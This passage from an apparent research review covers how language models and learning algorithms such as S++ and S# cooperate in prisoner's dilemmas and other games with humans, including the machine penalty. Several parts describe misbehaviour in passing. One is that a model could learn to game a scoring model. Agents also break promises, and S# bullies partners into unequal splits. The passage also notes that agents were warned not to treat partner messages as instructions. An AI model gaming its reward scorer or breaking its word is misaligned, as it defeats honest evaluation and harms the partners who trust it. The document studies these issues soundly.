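By default, o1-mini and o3-mini mostly pursued their own utility, but they became more altruistic when agents could post messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the group first, even when this lowered their own utility. Yet DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma and public goods game. The instructions may explain the contrast, because Li and colleagues told agents to consider both their own utility and the total. Reasoning may make a model better at pursuing whatever goal the prompt suggests, which is often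 the model's own payoff when the prompt only describes a game.

Experiments with newer models also give no simple ranking. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compares eleven models, including GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, in a game with a shared resource. Models that reasoned accurately about the game did not always make the resource last longer. GPT-4o and o3 did well at both, but o4-mini's groups survived for less time even though it was almost perfect on several reasoning tasks.

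A newer model can also contribute less than an older one without explicit reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in at least 99 percent of its decisions in a public goods game, however many past rounds it was shown. Llama-4-Scout-17B, from the next generation, always cooperated when it was shown no history, but only about 70 percent of the time when it was shown 40 or 80 rounds.

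*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups of models in an earlier simulation, GovSim, failed to preserve a renewable resource. It argues for specifying the environment in which models cooperate instead of treating cooperation as a fixed property of a model. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines failures that selfish incentives don't explain, in which models do not collaborate even though helping has no downside for them.

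### Fine-tuning with social rewards

Developers can also train a language model to cooperate by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a narrower task. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned a model by reinforcement learning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with rewards based on two ethical theories.

The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, named after the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, is a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The designer can use this penalty alone or add it to the model's own payoff. The table uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, sets the penalty at 3, and assumes the partner cooperated in the previous round.

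| Model's action / partner's action | Own payoff | Utilitarian reward | Own payoff with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 2 | −2 |

Within a single round, the utilitarian reward always favours cooperation, so it leaves the model as open to exploitation as Morri and colleagues' cooperative policy. The combined reward also favours cooperation, unless the partner defected last time. The penalty then disappears and defection becomes the better choice, as in tit-for-tat. The penalty alone gives the model no reason to retaliate, because both actions earn 0 after the partner defects.

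Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a previously learned selfish strategy. Some of the strategies carried over from the prisoner's dilemma to other two-player games. This is harder with the utilitarian reward, because the model must notice when different payoffs change which action is best for the pair. The other reward is a penalty that the model can avoid in any game by never defecting.

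*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned a general principle. It also criticises rewarding the model's decision but not its reasoning. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) directly compares two versions of the training. One adds half of a moral score for the action to the game payoff, and the other adds half of a score for the reasoning. A second language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4, partly on whether it supports the action. Nobody has checked these scores against human moral judgements, so a model could learn to write whatever the scoring model rates highly.

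Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler method, in which the model imitates correct examples. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o trained on choices in a prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn. One version's examples came from a selfish utility function, and the other's came from *homo moralis*, which gives some weight to what a player would earn if the other player acted the same way. This resembles the reasoning in Kant-Q, except that the weight can vary. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a weight of one half, defecting against a cooperator is worth ½ · 5 + ½ · 1 = 3, the same as cooperating.

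*Pedagogical Games* reports the broadest test of transfer. Fine-tuning on games expressed only in numbers, without any moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35 percent in unrelated interactive environments. Repeated public goods games had this effect, but two-player reciprocity games did not. The games also could not be too simple or too complex for the model. These results limit what designers can expect from training on the prisoner's dilemma, although they do not contradict Tennant and colleagues, who found transfer to similar games.

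### A disposition or a memory of the textbook

Language models have almost certainly read about the prisoner's dilemma, so their choices may repeat what they have read. This could make them selfish as easily as cooperative, because textbooks teach both that defection is the rational choice in a single round and that tit-for-tat does well in repeated play. A reasoning model may treat the game as an exam question and look for the expected answer. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's own reasoning steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest.

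Researchers can make a game harder to recognise. Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that they would play repeatedly, so that the models could not rely on published advice about repeated games. Tennant and colleagues renamed and swapped the action labels, which tests whether a model has learned something about the game or only to produce the word that earned a reward. But a model can still recognise a renamed prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs.

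New payoffs are a stronger test if a remembered answer and a real preference would lead to different actions. Some of the public goods scenarios that Abels and colleagues designed do this by making one player's earnings worth more than the other's. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to each player, but the model's earnings convert into money at twice the partner's rate. Giving a token costs the model 0.53 and brings the partner 0.40, so it lowers their joint earnings. A model that has memorised that contributing helps the group would still contribute, but one that prefers higher total welfare would stop.

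The gap that Abels and colleagues found between choice tests and games could also come from memorization. Most of the choice tests are well known, and a model may have learned that people admire an equal split. The gap would also arise if a model had a real but weak concern for others and set it aside when it conflicted with other aims. People also act more fairly in some contexts than in others, so inconsistency alone does not show that a preference is not real.

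A more useful criterion is therefore whether a preference predicts behaviour elsewhere. Abels and colleagues fitted their formula to a model's choices in one game, then used it to predict the model's choices in another. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. But each model had the same character instructions in both games, so the consistency may have come from the prompt. They also used only one wording for each game and each character, and they cite evidence that models' choices change with the order of the options.

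The results in *Pedagogical Games* are harder to attribute to memory of a known game, because the behaviour changed in environments that looked nothing like the training games. They are evidence that training can create a disposition, but not that models already have one when they first face a social dilemma.

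## S#: a learning algorithm that plays repeated games with people

S# (pronounced "S sharp") is a learning algorithm for repeated games between two players. It tells its partner what it plans to do and takes the partner's proposals into account. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues developed it from an older algorithm, S++, and had it play with people. The learning algorithms in the earlier sections played only with other programs.

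### A contest of 25 algorithms

Crandall and colleagues first compared 25 existing algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. The algorithms played each other in two-player games in which each player has two actions. There are 144 such games, including the prisoner's dilemma, if each player ranks the four outcomes from best to worst without ties. Matches lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

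The algorithms were ranked on six measures at each of three match lengths, which gave 18 rankings. The measures were an algorithm's average payoff over all games and partners, the share of partners against which it earned more than any other algorithm, its worst relative score, its success in a simulated population where profitable algorithms spread, and its results in two kinds of elimination tournament.

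| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff (100 / 1,000 / 50,000 rounds) | Mean of 18 ranks | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Bully | 3 / 2 / 1 | 4.8 | 1 and 20 |
| S | 5 / 5 / 8 | 6.4 | 3 and 10 |
| Q-learning | 17 / 17 / 7 | 14.4 | 4 and 20 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 / 14 / 22 | 15.3 | 8 and 23 |
| Exp3 | 19 / 23 / 11 | 17.2 | 6 and 25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 / 17 / 24 | 17.6 | 9 and 25 |
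| Random choice | 24 / 25 / 25 | 24.4 | 23 and 25 |

Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do well in the prisoner's dilemma but not across the whole set of games, and they fell behind in long matches because they do not adapt to their partners. A fixed rule can fail in the game of Chicken, for example. In a version used in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014), a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0.33, and two defectors get nothing. Against a partner who always defects, a player who always answers defection with defection earns 0 in every round instead of the 0.33 they would get by cooperating.

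Exp3 and other algorithms that minimise regret also did poorly. Regret doesn't account for how the partner would have reacted to a different strategy, so Crandall proposed a measure called disappointment. It is the payoff the player would have earned by following the best available strategy from the start, given the partner's reactions to it, minus the payoff the player actually earned.

Crandall's example is a prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who defects for 20 rounds earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, an average of 1.2. A player who always cooperates earns 3 per round. The defector has no regret but a disappointment of 1.8, while the cooperator has a regret of 2 and no disappointment. Crandall also showed that no algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown partner.

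S++ came first or second in all 18 rankings, but it had an advantage over Q-learning. It starts with both players' payoffs and a set of prepared strategies, while Q-learning has to find good actions by trial and error.

### How S++ chooses a strategy

S++ is an expert algorithm, which means that it has a set of strategies, called experts, and repeatedly decides which one to follow. Before play begins, it looks for compromises that the two players might accept. It does this by finding the joint plan that maximises

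ω · own payoff + (1 − ω) · partner's payoff

for several values of ω between 0 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma above, ω = 0.9 gives 5 to S++ and 0 to the partner, ω = 0.5 gives 3 to each, and ω = 0.1 gives 0 to S++ and 5 to the partner. Alternating between two of these plans produces three more compromises, with average payoffs of 4 and 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, or 1.5 and 4. An altruist maximises the same kind of weighted sum, but S++ uses it only to list possible agreements. Its own goal is still its own payoff.

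S++ keeps five compromises, ranging from fair to one-sided, and makes two experts from each. One plays its part of the compromise and relies on the partner to do the same. The other is a trigger strategy, which also punishes deviations until the partner no longer gains from them, much as amTFT does. The remaining three of the 13 experts are a strategy that guarantees the highest payoff a player can secure whatever the partner does, a preventive strategy, and a reinforcement learner that models the partner's behaviour and looks for the best response to it.

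The choice among experts depends on an aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that S++ treats as achievable. S++ estimates the most that each expert could earn and removes the experts whose potential is below α. It then chooses among the rest by satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. S++ keeps the current expert as long as its payoffs meet the aspiration level and tries others if they do not. After following an expert for m rounds with an average payoff of R, it updates the level:

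new α = λᵐ · old α + (1 − λᵐ) · R

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 makes the aspiration level change slowly.

Suppose α starts at 3, S++ follows each expert for two rounds, and λ² is 0.8. To keep the example short, S++ has only four experts. The bullying expert aims for an average of 4, the fair one for 3, the turn-taking one for 2.5 and the submissive one for 1.5. The partner defects in the first five rounds and then cooperates.

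| Rounds | α at the start | Experts that can meet it | Expert followed | Payoffs of S++ | New α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 3.00 | Bullying, fair | Bullying | 1, 1 | 2.60 |
| 3–4 | 2.60 | Bullying, fair | Fair | 0, 1 | 2.18 |
| 5–6 | 2.18 | Bullying, fair, turn-taking | Fair | 1, 3 | 2.14 |
| 7–8 | 2.14 | Bullying, fair, turn-taking | Fair | 3, 3 | 2.32 |

The bullying expert's target is to defect every second round while the partner always cooperates. The partner refuses, so both earn 1. The fair expert cooperates in round 3 while the partner defects, then defects for two rounds, long enough to make the partner's defection unprofitable. Both cooperate from round 6. S++ could have switched experts after round 4 or round 6, because its payoffs were still too low, but the example assumes it did not. From round 8 it has no reason to switch, since it earns 3, which is above its aspiration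 level.

If bullying had worked, S++ would have averaged 4 in the first two rounds and α would have risen to 3.2, ruling out the fair expert. In simulations of Chicken, S++ learned in this way to exploit a simple reinforcement learner. Its predecessor S, which does not remove experts, did not do so consistently. S++ tried bullying a copy of itself and then switched to fair cooperation, and it gave in to the Bully algorithm. S++ therefore protects itself well against selfish opponents, but it is fair mainly to partners that resist unfair treatment.

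### What comes from psychology and what from machine learning

According to *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, the aspiration level in algorithm S comes from the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) say that learning models based on aspirations are well established in behavioural psychology. The rule is related to win-stay, lose-shift, but it repeats or changes a whole strategy instead of a single action, and its standard for a good result changes with experience. Crandall and colleagues also compare it to recognition-primed decision-making, Gary Klein's account of how experienced people settle quickly on a workable option.

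S# takes its expert-algorithm framework, the calculation that finds compromises and the reinforcement learner among its experts from computer science. The rule for choosing among experts and the set of experts both matter. Exp3, which used a standard rule to choose from the same rich set, had a mean rank of 17.2, while S++ with a simpler set had a mean rank of 6.1.

Crandall and Goodrich describe an earlier satisficing algorithm that learned to cooperate with copies of itself in a social dilemma without leaving itself open to exploitation. It did this without information about the game or the other player's actions. S++ needs both players' payoffs, but it usually learns to cooperate with other algorithms within relatively few rounds. Many learning algorithms take thousands of rounds, far too many for a human partner.

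### People and S++ fail to cooperate

Crandall and colleagues next had people play four repeated games with another person, with S++ or with a reinforcement learner. Each game lasted at least 50 rounds. S++ and its human partners reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds. Two copies of S++ reached it much more often, but people also failed to cooperate consistently with each other.

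To compare different games, Crandall and colleagues define the cooperative outcome as the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what each can guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee 1, so mutual cooperation scores (3 − 1) · (3 − 1) = 4. Taking turns at exploiting each other gives each player an average of 2.5, which scores only (2.5 − 1) · (2.5 − 1) = 2.25.

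In earlier experiments, people cooperated more in repeated games when they could use cheap talk (free, non-binding messages). S++ could neither send messages nor respond to them. This was easy to change because each of its experts follows a plan that a person can understand, such as splitting fairly or punishing a broken agreement, whereas an ordinary Q-learner has only a table of numbers.

### How S# speaks and listens

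S# attaches phrases to the stages of each expert's plan. For example, a trigger strategy that offers a fair compromise begins by proposing the joint plan and threatening to punish deviations. It then praises the partner for complying or complains if the partner deviates. If the deviation was profitable, it announces the punishment and afterward tells the partner they are forgiven. Both players choose their messages from a fixed list of 19 phrases, which Crandall and colleagues group into categories such as praise and threats, and neither sees the other's message before sending its own.

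The messages come from the expert that S# is following, so they normally match what it does next. Knowing S#'s next move could help a partner exploit it, so S# stops sending messages when the partner repeatedly ignores its proposals.

When the partner proposes a plan, S# considers only the experts that fit the proposal and can meet S#'s aspiration level. If the partner in the example above had proposed mutual cooperation before round 1, S# would have dropped the bullying expert and could have cooperated immediately. At an aspiration level of 3.2, no expert that offers mutual cooperation would qualify, so S# would ignore the proposal and choose as S++ does. S# also considers a partner's proposals less often if the partner breaks them, because otherwise a person could keep proposing cooperation and then defect.

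### What changed when the players could talk

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies of S# with a total of 220 participants and 472 repeated games. In the final study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, in which cooperating means taking turns. They played through a computer that hid whether their partner was human, and only some of them could exchange messages. The table shows how often both players cooperated.

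| Pair | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Low | About twice as high |
| A person and S# | Low | About twice as high |
| Two copies of S# | About as high as people with messages | Highest |

S# cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other. Talking probably increased cooperation largely by speeding up coordination, since pairs that could talk reached two successive rounds of mutual cooperation sooner. Payoffs also tended to be higher when mutual cooperation was more frequent, with a correlation of 0.91 across the final study.

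People rated S# and human partners similarly for intelligence, clarity of intentions and usefulness of communication. The differences in ratings were not statistically significant, but there were only 36 pairings of each type involving a person, too few to rule out moderate differences. Many people could not tell whether their partner was human. S# sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise.

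Crandall and colleagues attribute the advantage of two S# players over two people to loyalty and honesty. Once both players were cooperating, S# rarely defected. Many people did, and they almost always earned less as a result. A sizable share of participants also broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as two copies of S# if everyone had been loyal and kept their word.

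The estimate assumes that all other behaviour would have stayed the same, but people might have trusted reliable partners sooner or tried harder to exploit them. The estimate still suggests that people lost much of the available benefit after reaching an agreement, so a machine that only helps people find agreements would leave part of the problem unsolved.

### A robot with different ideas of fairness

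In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) studied a harder game, the Block Dilemma. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. Each player earns the value of their blocks if all three have the same colour, the same shape or nothing in common, and otherwise loses money.

In a similar game used by Crandall and colleagues, a safe division gives each player 18 points. A player who gets all the squares earns 40, and the other earns 10. Taking turns therefore gives each player an average of 25, but whoever goes second must first accept 10 instead of 18 and trust the partner to give up the squares next time.

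Human pairs who could not communicate never took turns with the squares in successive rounds, and most eventually settled on the safe division. Two copies of S# often learned to take turns even without messages, because S# rules out the safe division while its aspiration level is above 18. During that time it tries either turn-taking or bullying, so it clashes with a person who wants to play safe.

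Whiting and colleagues then had 45 people each play 15 rounds with a robot arm controlled by S#. Participants could always speak to the robot, but the robot's signals varied. When it gave none, the players cooperated in about 25 percent of rounds. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot announced its plans, when it showed facial expressions and commented on its feelings, and when it did both. Expressions and comments alone raised overall cooperation significantly, so people were responding to more than the content of the plans.

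The table shows both players' combined average earnings per round and compares them with those of people who could talk freely. The ratio uses the best result measured in these groups because even people who could talk did not always cooperate.

| Pair | Joint earnings per round | 2.16 ÷ earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, free to talk | $2.16 | 1 |
| Person and robot that announces plans | $1.80 | 1.2 |
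| Two people, no communication | $1.34 | 1.6 |
| Person and robot that does not announce plans | $1.22 | 1.8 |

The higher joint earnings were split unequally. Over all conditions, the robot earned $0.90 per round and its human partners earned $0.61. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could announce plans, the robot proposed that it always get the squares, while people made such a demand in only four. The robot's proposals are to be expected from an algorithm that first looks for high payoffs for itself.

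In a final experiment, ten people played without communicating against a person who secretly followed S#'s instructions. They fought about as much as people who faced the silent robot and earned about half as much as people playing with each other. This suggests that the conflict came mainly from S#'s strategy rather than from its being a machine. However, the sample was small, and the difference in cooperation between this group and the human pairs was only marginally significant (p = 0.087).

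### When people know their partner is a machine

A larger experiment did find an effect of knowing that the partner was a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports on 698 people who played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or with S++. Roughly half received correct information about their partner, and the rest false information. This design separates the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of people's beliefs about the partner.

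People cooperated in 46 percent of their decisions with S++ and in 41 percent with other people. These figures count individual decisions, so they cannot be compared with the earlier figure of 30 percent, which counts rounds in which both players cooperated. Cooperation between people declined over the game, while people's cooperation with S++ stayed fairly constant.

Telling people that S++ was a machine lowered their cooperation by about ten percentage points, which was more than the advantage S++ had over a human partner. S++ then did worse than a partner known to be human for much of the game, and caught up only because cooperation between people had declined. This is an example of the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine.

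The penalty was not statistically significant in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a partner they believed was a machine, whatever it had done before. Their reluctance did not fade with experience, and the aspiration rule may have helped it persist. S++ started with an aspiration level of 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and lowered it as people defected. The level fell further when people knew that S++ was a machine, and a lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

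Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the machine like a human, but these participants cooperated no more than others who knew their partner was a machine.

The experiment used S++, which sends no messages, so it does not show whether S# could overcome the penalty by talking. The results with the robot are encouraging, since its partners could see that it was a machine and still cooperated more when it gave signals. But Whiting and colleagues had no group that exchanged messages with a disguised S#, so the size of the disclosure penalty when S# can talk remains unknown.

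Hiding the machine's identity would avoid the penalty but would deceive people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a machine cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), hopes people will have a right to know they are dealing with a machine in most situations, and at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

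### Two players, known payoffs and fixed phrases

S# works only with two players who know the game and each other's payoffs. If it didn't know its partner's payoffs, it could not work out which compromises the partner might accept or how long to punish a deviation. The payoffs also stay the same from round to round. In a larger group, S# would need to negotiate over many more possible agreements. Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in only five games, though they chose these to represent different types of game.

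The fixed phrases are most precise in simple games, where a player can name the exact actions it proposes. In the Block Game, S# can propose only that the players cooperate or that one of them get the higher payoff, and the partner has to work out which blocks this means. An early version of S# that sent messages but did not respond to its partner's still earned substantially more with human partners in this game than it did without messages.

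A richer vocabulary would let people explain more complicated plans, but it would make honesty harder to guarantee. With a short list of phrases, a designer can tie each one to a specific stage of an expert's plan. A language model that writes its own messages has no built-in link between those messages and its later actions.

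## Fair language-model agents with human partners

Unlike S#, a language model can discuss a plan in its own words, but fluent conversation does not necessarily remove the machine penalty, which is people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. How a designer should address it depends on whether people distrust machines or feel less bad about taking advantage of them.

### Why people cooperate less with machines

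In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to separate these explanations. In the first four, online participants played a single round with either an anonymous person or an AI agent that imitated human choices. They also predicted what their partner would do. If people distrust machines, they should expect less cooperation from the AI agent than from a person.

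The clearest result came from a trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player.

| Game | Expected a person / an AI agent to cooperate | Cooperated with a person / an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
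| Trust game, second player | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Stag hunt | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

None of the differences in expectations was statistically significant. People trusted the AI agent about as much as they trusted a person, but they were much more likely to exploit it once it had trusted them.

The stag hunt tests whether people just want to beat a machine. In this version, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 50 instead of the 100 they would get by cooperating, but finishes ahead of the partner, who gets nothing. Few people gave up money for that lead, and their cooperation with the two kinds of partner did not differ significantly.

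In the last experiment, the partner took a risk for the participant with no prospect of gaining from it. The participant could then split the proceeds equally or keep everything. Of the participants, 43 percent split the proceeds with a human partner and 22 percent did so with an AI agent. Those who exploited the AI agent also reported much less guilt than those who exploited a person.

In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, people seem to put a lower weight, β, on being ahead when their partner is a machine. The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments paid each player 70 if both cooperated. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got 0. A player therefore needs a β of at least 0.3 to cooperate with a cooperator. Someone with a β of 0.4 towards people and 0.2 towards machines would cooperate only with people.

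Exploitation can also leave the machine worse off for trusting people. An AI agent that trusts a human second player earns 0.34 · 70 = 24 points on average, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. If it learned from this and stopped trusting people, joint earnings would fall from about 114 points to 60. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their dealings with people may become less cooperative for this reason.

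The evidence is stronger for the trust game than for the other games. In the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, the difference in cooperation was significant in a one-sided test, but both results would be near the usual 5 percent threshold in a two-sided test. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and Chicken with other descriptions of the AI agent, people again exploited the agent in the trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker.

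The penalty may also depend on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports on 203 people in Japan who played the same prisoner's dilemma. They cooperated with human partners 41 percent of the time and with AI agents 42 percent of the time, compared with 49 and 36 percent in the American data. As in the United States, they expected similar behaviour from both kinds of partner. With only about 100 people in each group, the difference between the countries could be due to chance, so this game alone is weak evidence of a cultural difference.

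### Three personas for one language model

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether a language model could win as much cooperation as a person. They had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. In every round, each player sent two messages in their own words, and then both players simultaneously chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 points and the cooperator got 10.

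Half the students knew whether they were playing with people or with "intelligent machines". The other half knew only that their partners might be either. Within each half, 144 students played with people and 144 with each of three agents based on GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

The agents' instructions differed only in a short description of the character to play. The selfish character cares only about its own payoff. The cooperative character wants to help its partner and to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own. The fair character wants to maximise its own payoff and also cares about fairness and its partner's feelings and payoff, but it gives its own interests somewhat more weight.

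These descriptions contain no numbers, but the altruism formula used earlier shows how they could lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent weights its partner's payoff by a and its own by 1 − a. With these payoffs, it gains by cooperating with a cooperator if a is above 1/7, and with a defector only if a is above 3/7. An agent with a = 0 always defects, and one with a = 1/2 always cooperates. An agent with a = 0.3 cooperates if it thinks its partner is likely enough to do the same, roughly as one would expect of the fair character.

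The table shows the results when the students knew what kind of partner they had. The last column gives the difference in their overall cooperation rate, in percentage points.

| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Students who broke the agreement | Partners who broke it | Cooperation compared with human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 75.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% | −3.8 |
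| Cooperative agent | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% | −16.9 |
| Selfish agent | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% | −26.5 |

Only the fair agent drew nearly as much cooperation from people as a human partner did. The shortfall was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant (p = 0.3), compared with 0.52 for the cooperative agent and 0.97 for the selfish one. People took advantage of the cooperative agent, as they had in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues, even though it kept every promise.

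The confidence interval runs from 13 points below the human level to 5 points above it, so the fair agent may still have faced a penalty as large as the roughly ten points that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues measured for S++.

Some of the penalty seems to have remained, since students broke 57 percent of their agreements with fair agents and 45 percent of those with people. They cooperated almost as much with the fair agents overall because they reached more agreements with them. Multiplying the share of rounds that produced an agreement by the share of agreements kept implies that students made and kept an agreement in 38 percent of rounds with fair agents and 41 percent of rounds with people.

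The same rates give a rough estimate of welfare in rounds where the pair had agreed to cooperate, assuming the two players' choices were otherwise unrelated. The highest possible joint payoff is 140.

| Partner | Student's payoff | Partner's payoff | Joint payoff | 140 ÷ joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 51 | 51 | 103 | 1.36 |
| Fair agent | 71 | 38 | 109 | 1.28 |
| Cooperative agent | 77 | 29 | 106 | 1.32 |
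| Selfish agent | 46 | 41 | 87 | 1.60 |

On this estimate, a student and a fair agent earn slightly more together than two students do, because the agent breaks fewer promises than a student would. But most of the benefit goes to the student. The fair agent earns about 38 points, slightly less than the 40 each player gets from mutual defection, so it does not protect itself well from exploitation, although it wins cooperation as well as human partners do.

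### How solid the comparison is

Wang and colleagues did not assign students to the agents at random within one location. When students knew their partners' nature, the sessions with fair agents took place in Xi'an and the other sessions in Kunming. One of the two Xi'an groups was about four years older on average than most of the other groups. Differences between the students could therefore explain part of the fair agent's advantage over the cooperative agent.

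The half of the experiment without labels allows a partial check, because the human pairs and the sessions with fair agents were both in Xi'an. Cooperation with fair agents was only 2 points lower than between people. The sessions with cooperative agents were in Taiyuan, so the fair and cooperative agents were again paired with students from different cities.

Without labels, the cooperative agent's shortfall was also smaller, at 6 points instead of 17. Wang and colleagues found this smaller shortfall significant when they compared the two groups directly, but not after correcting for the number of comparisons. The agent may therefore do poorly partly because people are certain it is a machine. The students were fairly good at recognising the agents even without labels, but they were less certain than they would have been with labels.

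### Did broken promises help?

Wang and colleagues plotted each student's cooperation rate against the share of promises that the student's agents had broken. Cooperation rose with the share of broken promises at first, then fell sharply as they became common. Based on its coefficients, the fitted curve peaks at about 18 percent. Wang and colleagues connect the rise to strong reciprocity, people's willingness to cooperate and readiness to stop if others do not.

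The curve shows only a correlation, because nobody varied the number of broken promises independently of the agents' characters. The cooperative agent never broke a promise, while students who saw a few broken promises mostly played with the fair agent. These two agents also wrote different messages, and students thought the fair agent was more intelligent. Any of these differences could have produced the rise. Students' behaviour could also have affected the agents' choices, because each agent reviewed the results of its earlier rounds before choosing.

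An occasional broken promise gives a selfish person no financial reason to cooperate. Defecting gains 10 points against a cooperator and 30 against a defector, so the average gain from defecting rises from 10 to about 12 if the partner breaks 9.6 percent of its promises instead of keeping them all. Partners never met again, so a broken promise could not teach a particular student to cooperate next time. If it helped, it must have changed how students saw the agents or what they thought was normal behaviour.

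The questionnaires provide some support for such an effect. Students who expected more cooperation from the other students cooperated more themselves, and these expectations were highest among those who played with fair agents. The agents' perceived intelligence also predicted cooperation, but their perceived trustworthiness did not. However, the students answered after playing, so they may have described the agents and each other in a way that justified their own choices.

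Strong reciprocity describes the fair agents only loosely. Experts who read the agents' own explanations judged that fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result. Because both players choose at once, an agent can only guess whether its partner will defect, and it sometimes punishes someone who meant to cooperate. If students' and agents' choices were unrelated, about 43 percent of the fair agents' broken promises were to students who kept theirs. Each of those students got 10 points instead of 70, and the agent gained 10.

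### A prompt is not a learned rule

The fair agent's fairness comes from a few sentences and from how GPT-4 responds to them because of its earlier training. The agent has no fairness term in a reward and did not learn its behaviour by playing the game. The same sentences can produce different behaviour in another model. In simulations with four models, agents with the fair character broke promises least often when running on GPT-4 and most often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

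The selfish agent kept 28 percent of its promises, whereas a program that maximises its own payoff in a single round would break them all. Abels and colleagues also found that instructions strongly shifted language models' behaviour, but not exactly as intended.

Besides the description of the character, other instructions influenced the agents. Wang and colleagues never told the agents which action to choose, but they did tell them to work out both players' payoffs step by step, find an ideal pair of choices and write a message that would persuade the partner. They also warned the agents not to treat the partner's messages as instructions. A reinforcement learner in the prisoner's dilemma needs no such warning, because its partner can influence it only through the partner's moves and the rewards that follow.

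A trained preference is more stable in this respect. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained reinforcement learners with different social value orientations, the targets between selfishness and altruism that McKee and colleagues had used in Cleanup and Harvest. They then had 501 people play Coins with such agents and rate how warm and competent each seemed. These ratings predicted people's stated preferences among the agents better than game scores did. The ratings were also the better predictor of whether people, given a real choice after a round, played again with the same agent or played alone.

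People can want to play with an agent without cooperating with it. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, students rated the cooperative agent as more trustworthy and likeable than the fair one but defected against it more often. A selfish person in Coins would also choose a generous partner, because that partner leaves their coins alone. Designers therefore need to measure both how people feel about an agent and how they treat it.

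### Who receives the machine's earnings

People may exploit machines because they assume that nobody loses by it. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed 160 experiments and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States that varied only this information and whether the partner was a person or a machine.

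Some participants played a version of the dictator game, choosing between a more selfish and a less selfish division of money. Others made the same choices after a first player had let them decide. The table combines the results.

| Partner and recipient of its earnings | Less selfish choices |
|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% |
| A machine, with its earnings going to another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine, with its earnings going to its programmer | 23.5% |
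| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine, with nobody receiving its earnings | 9.4% |

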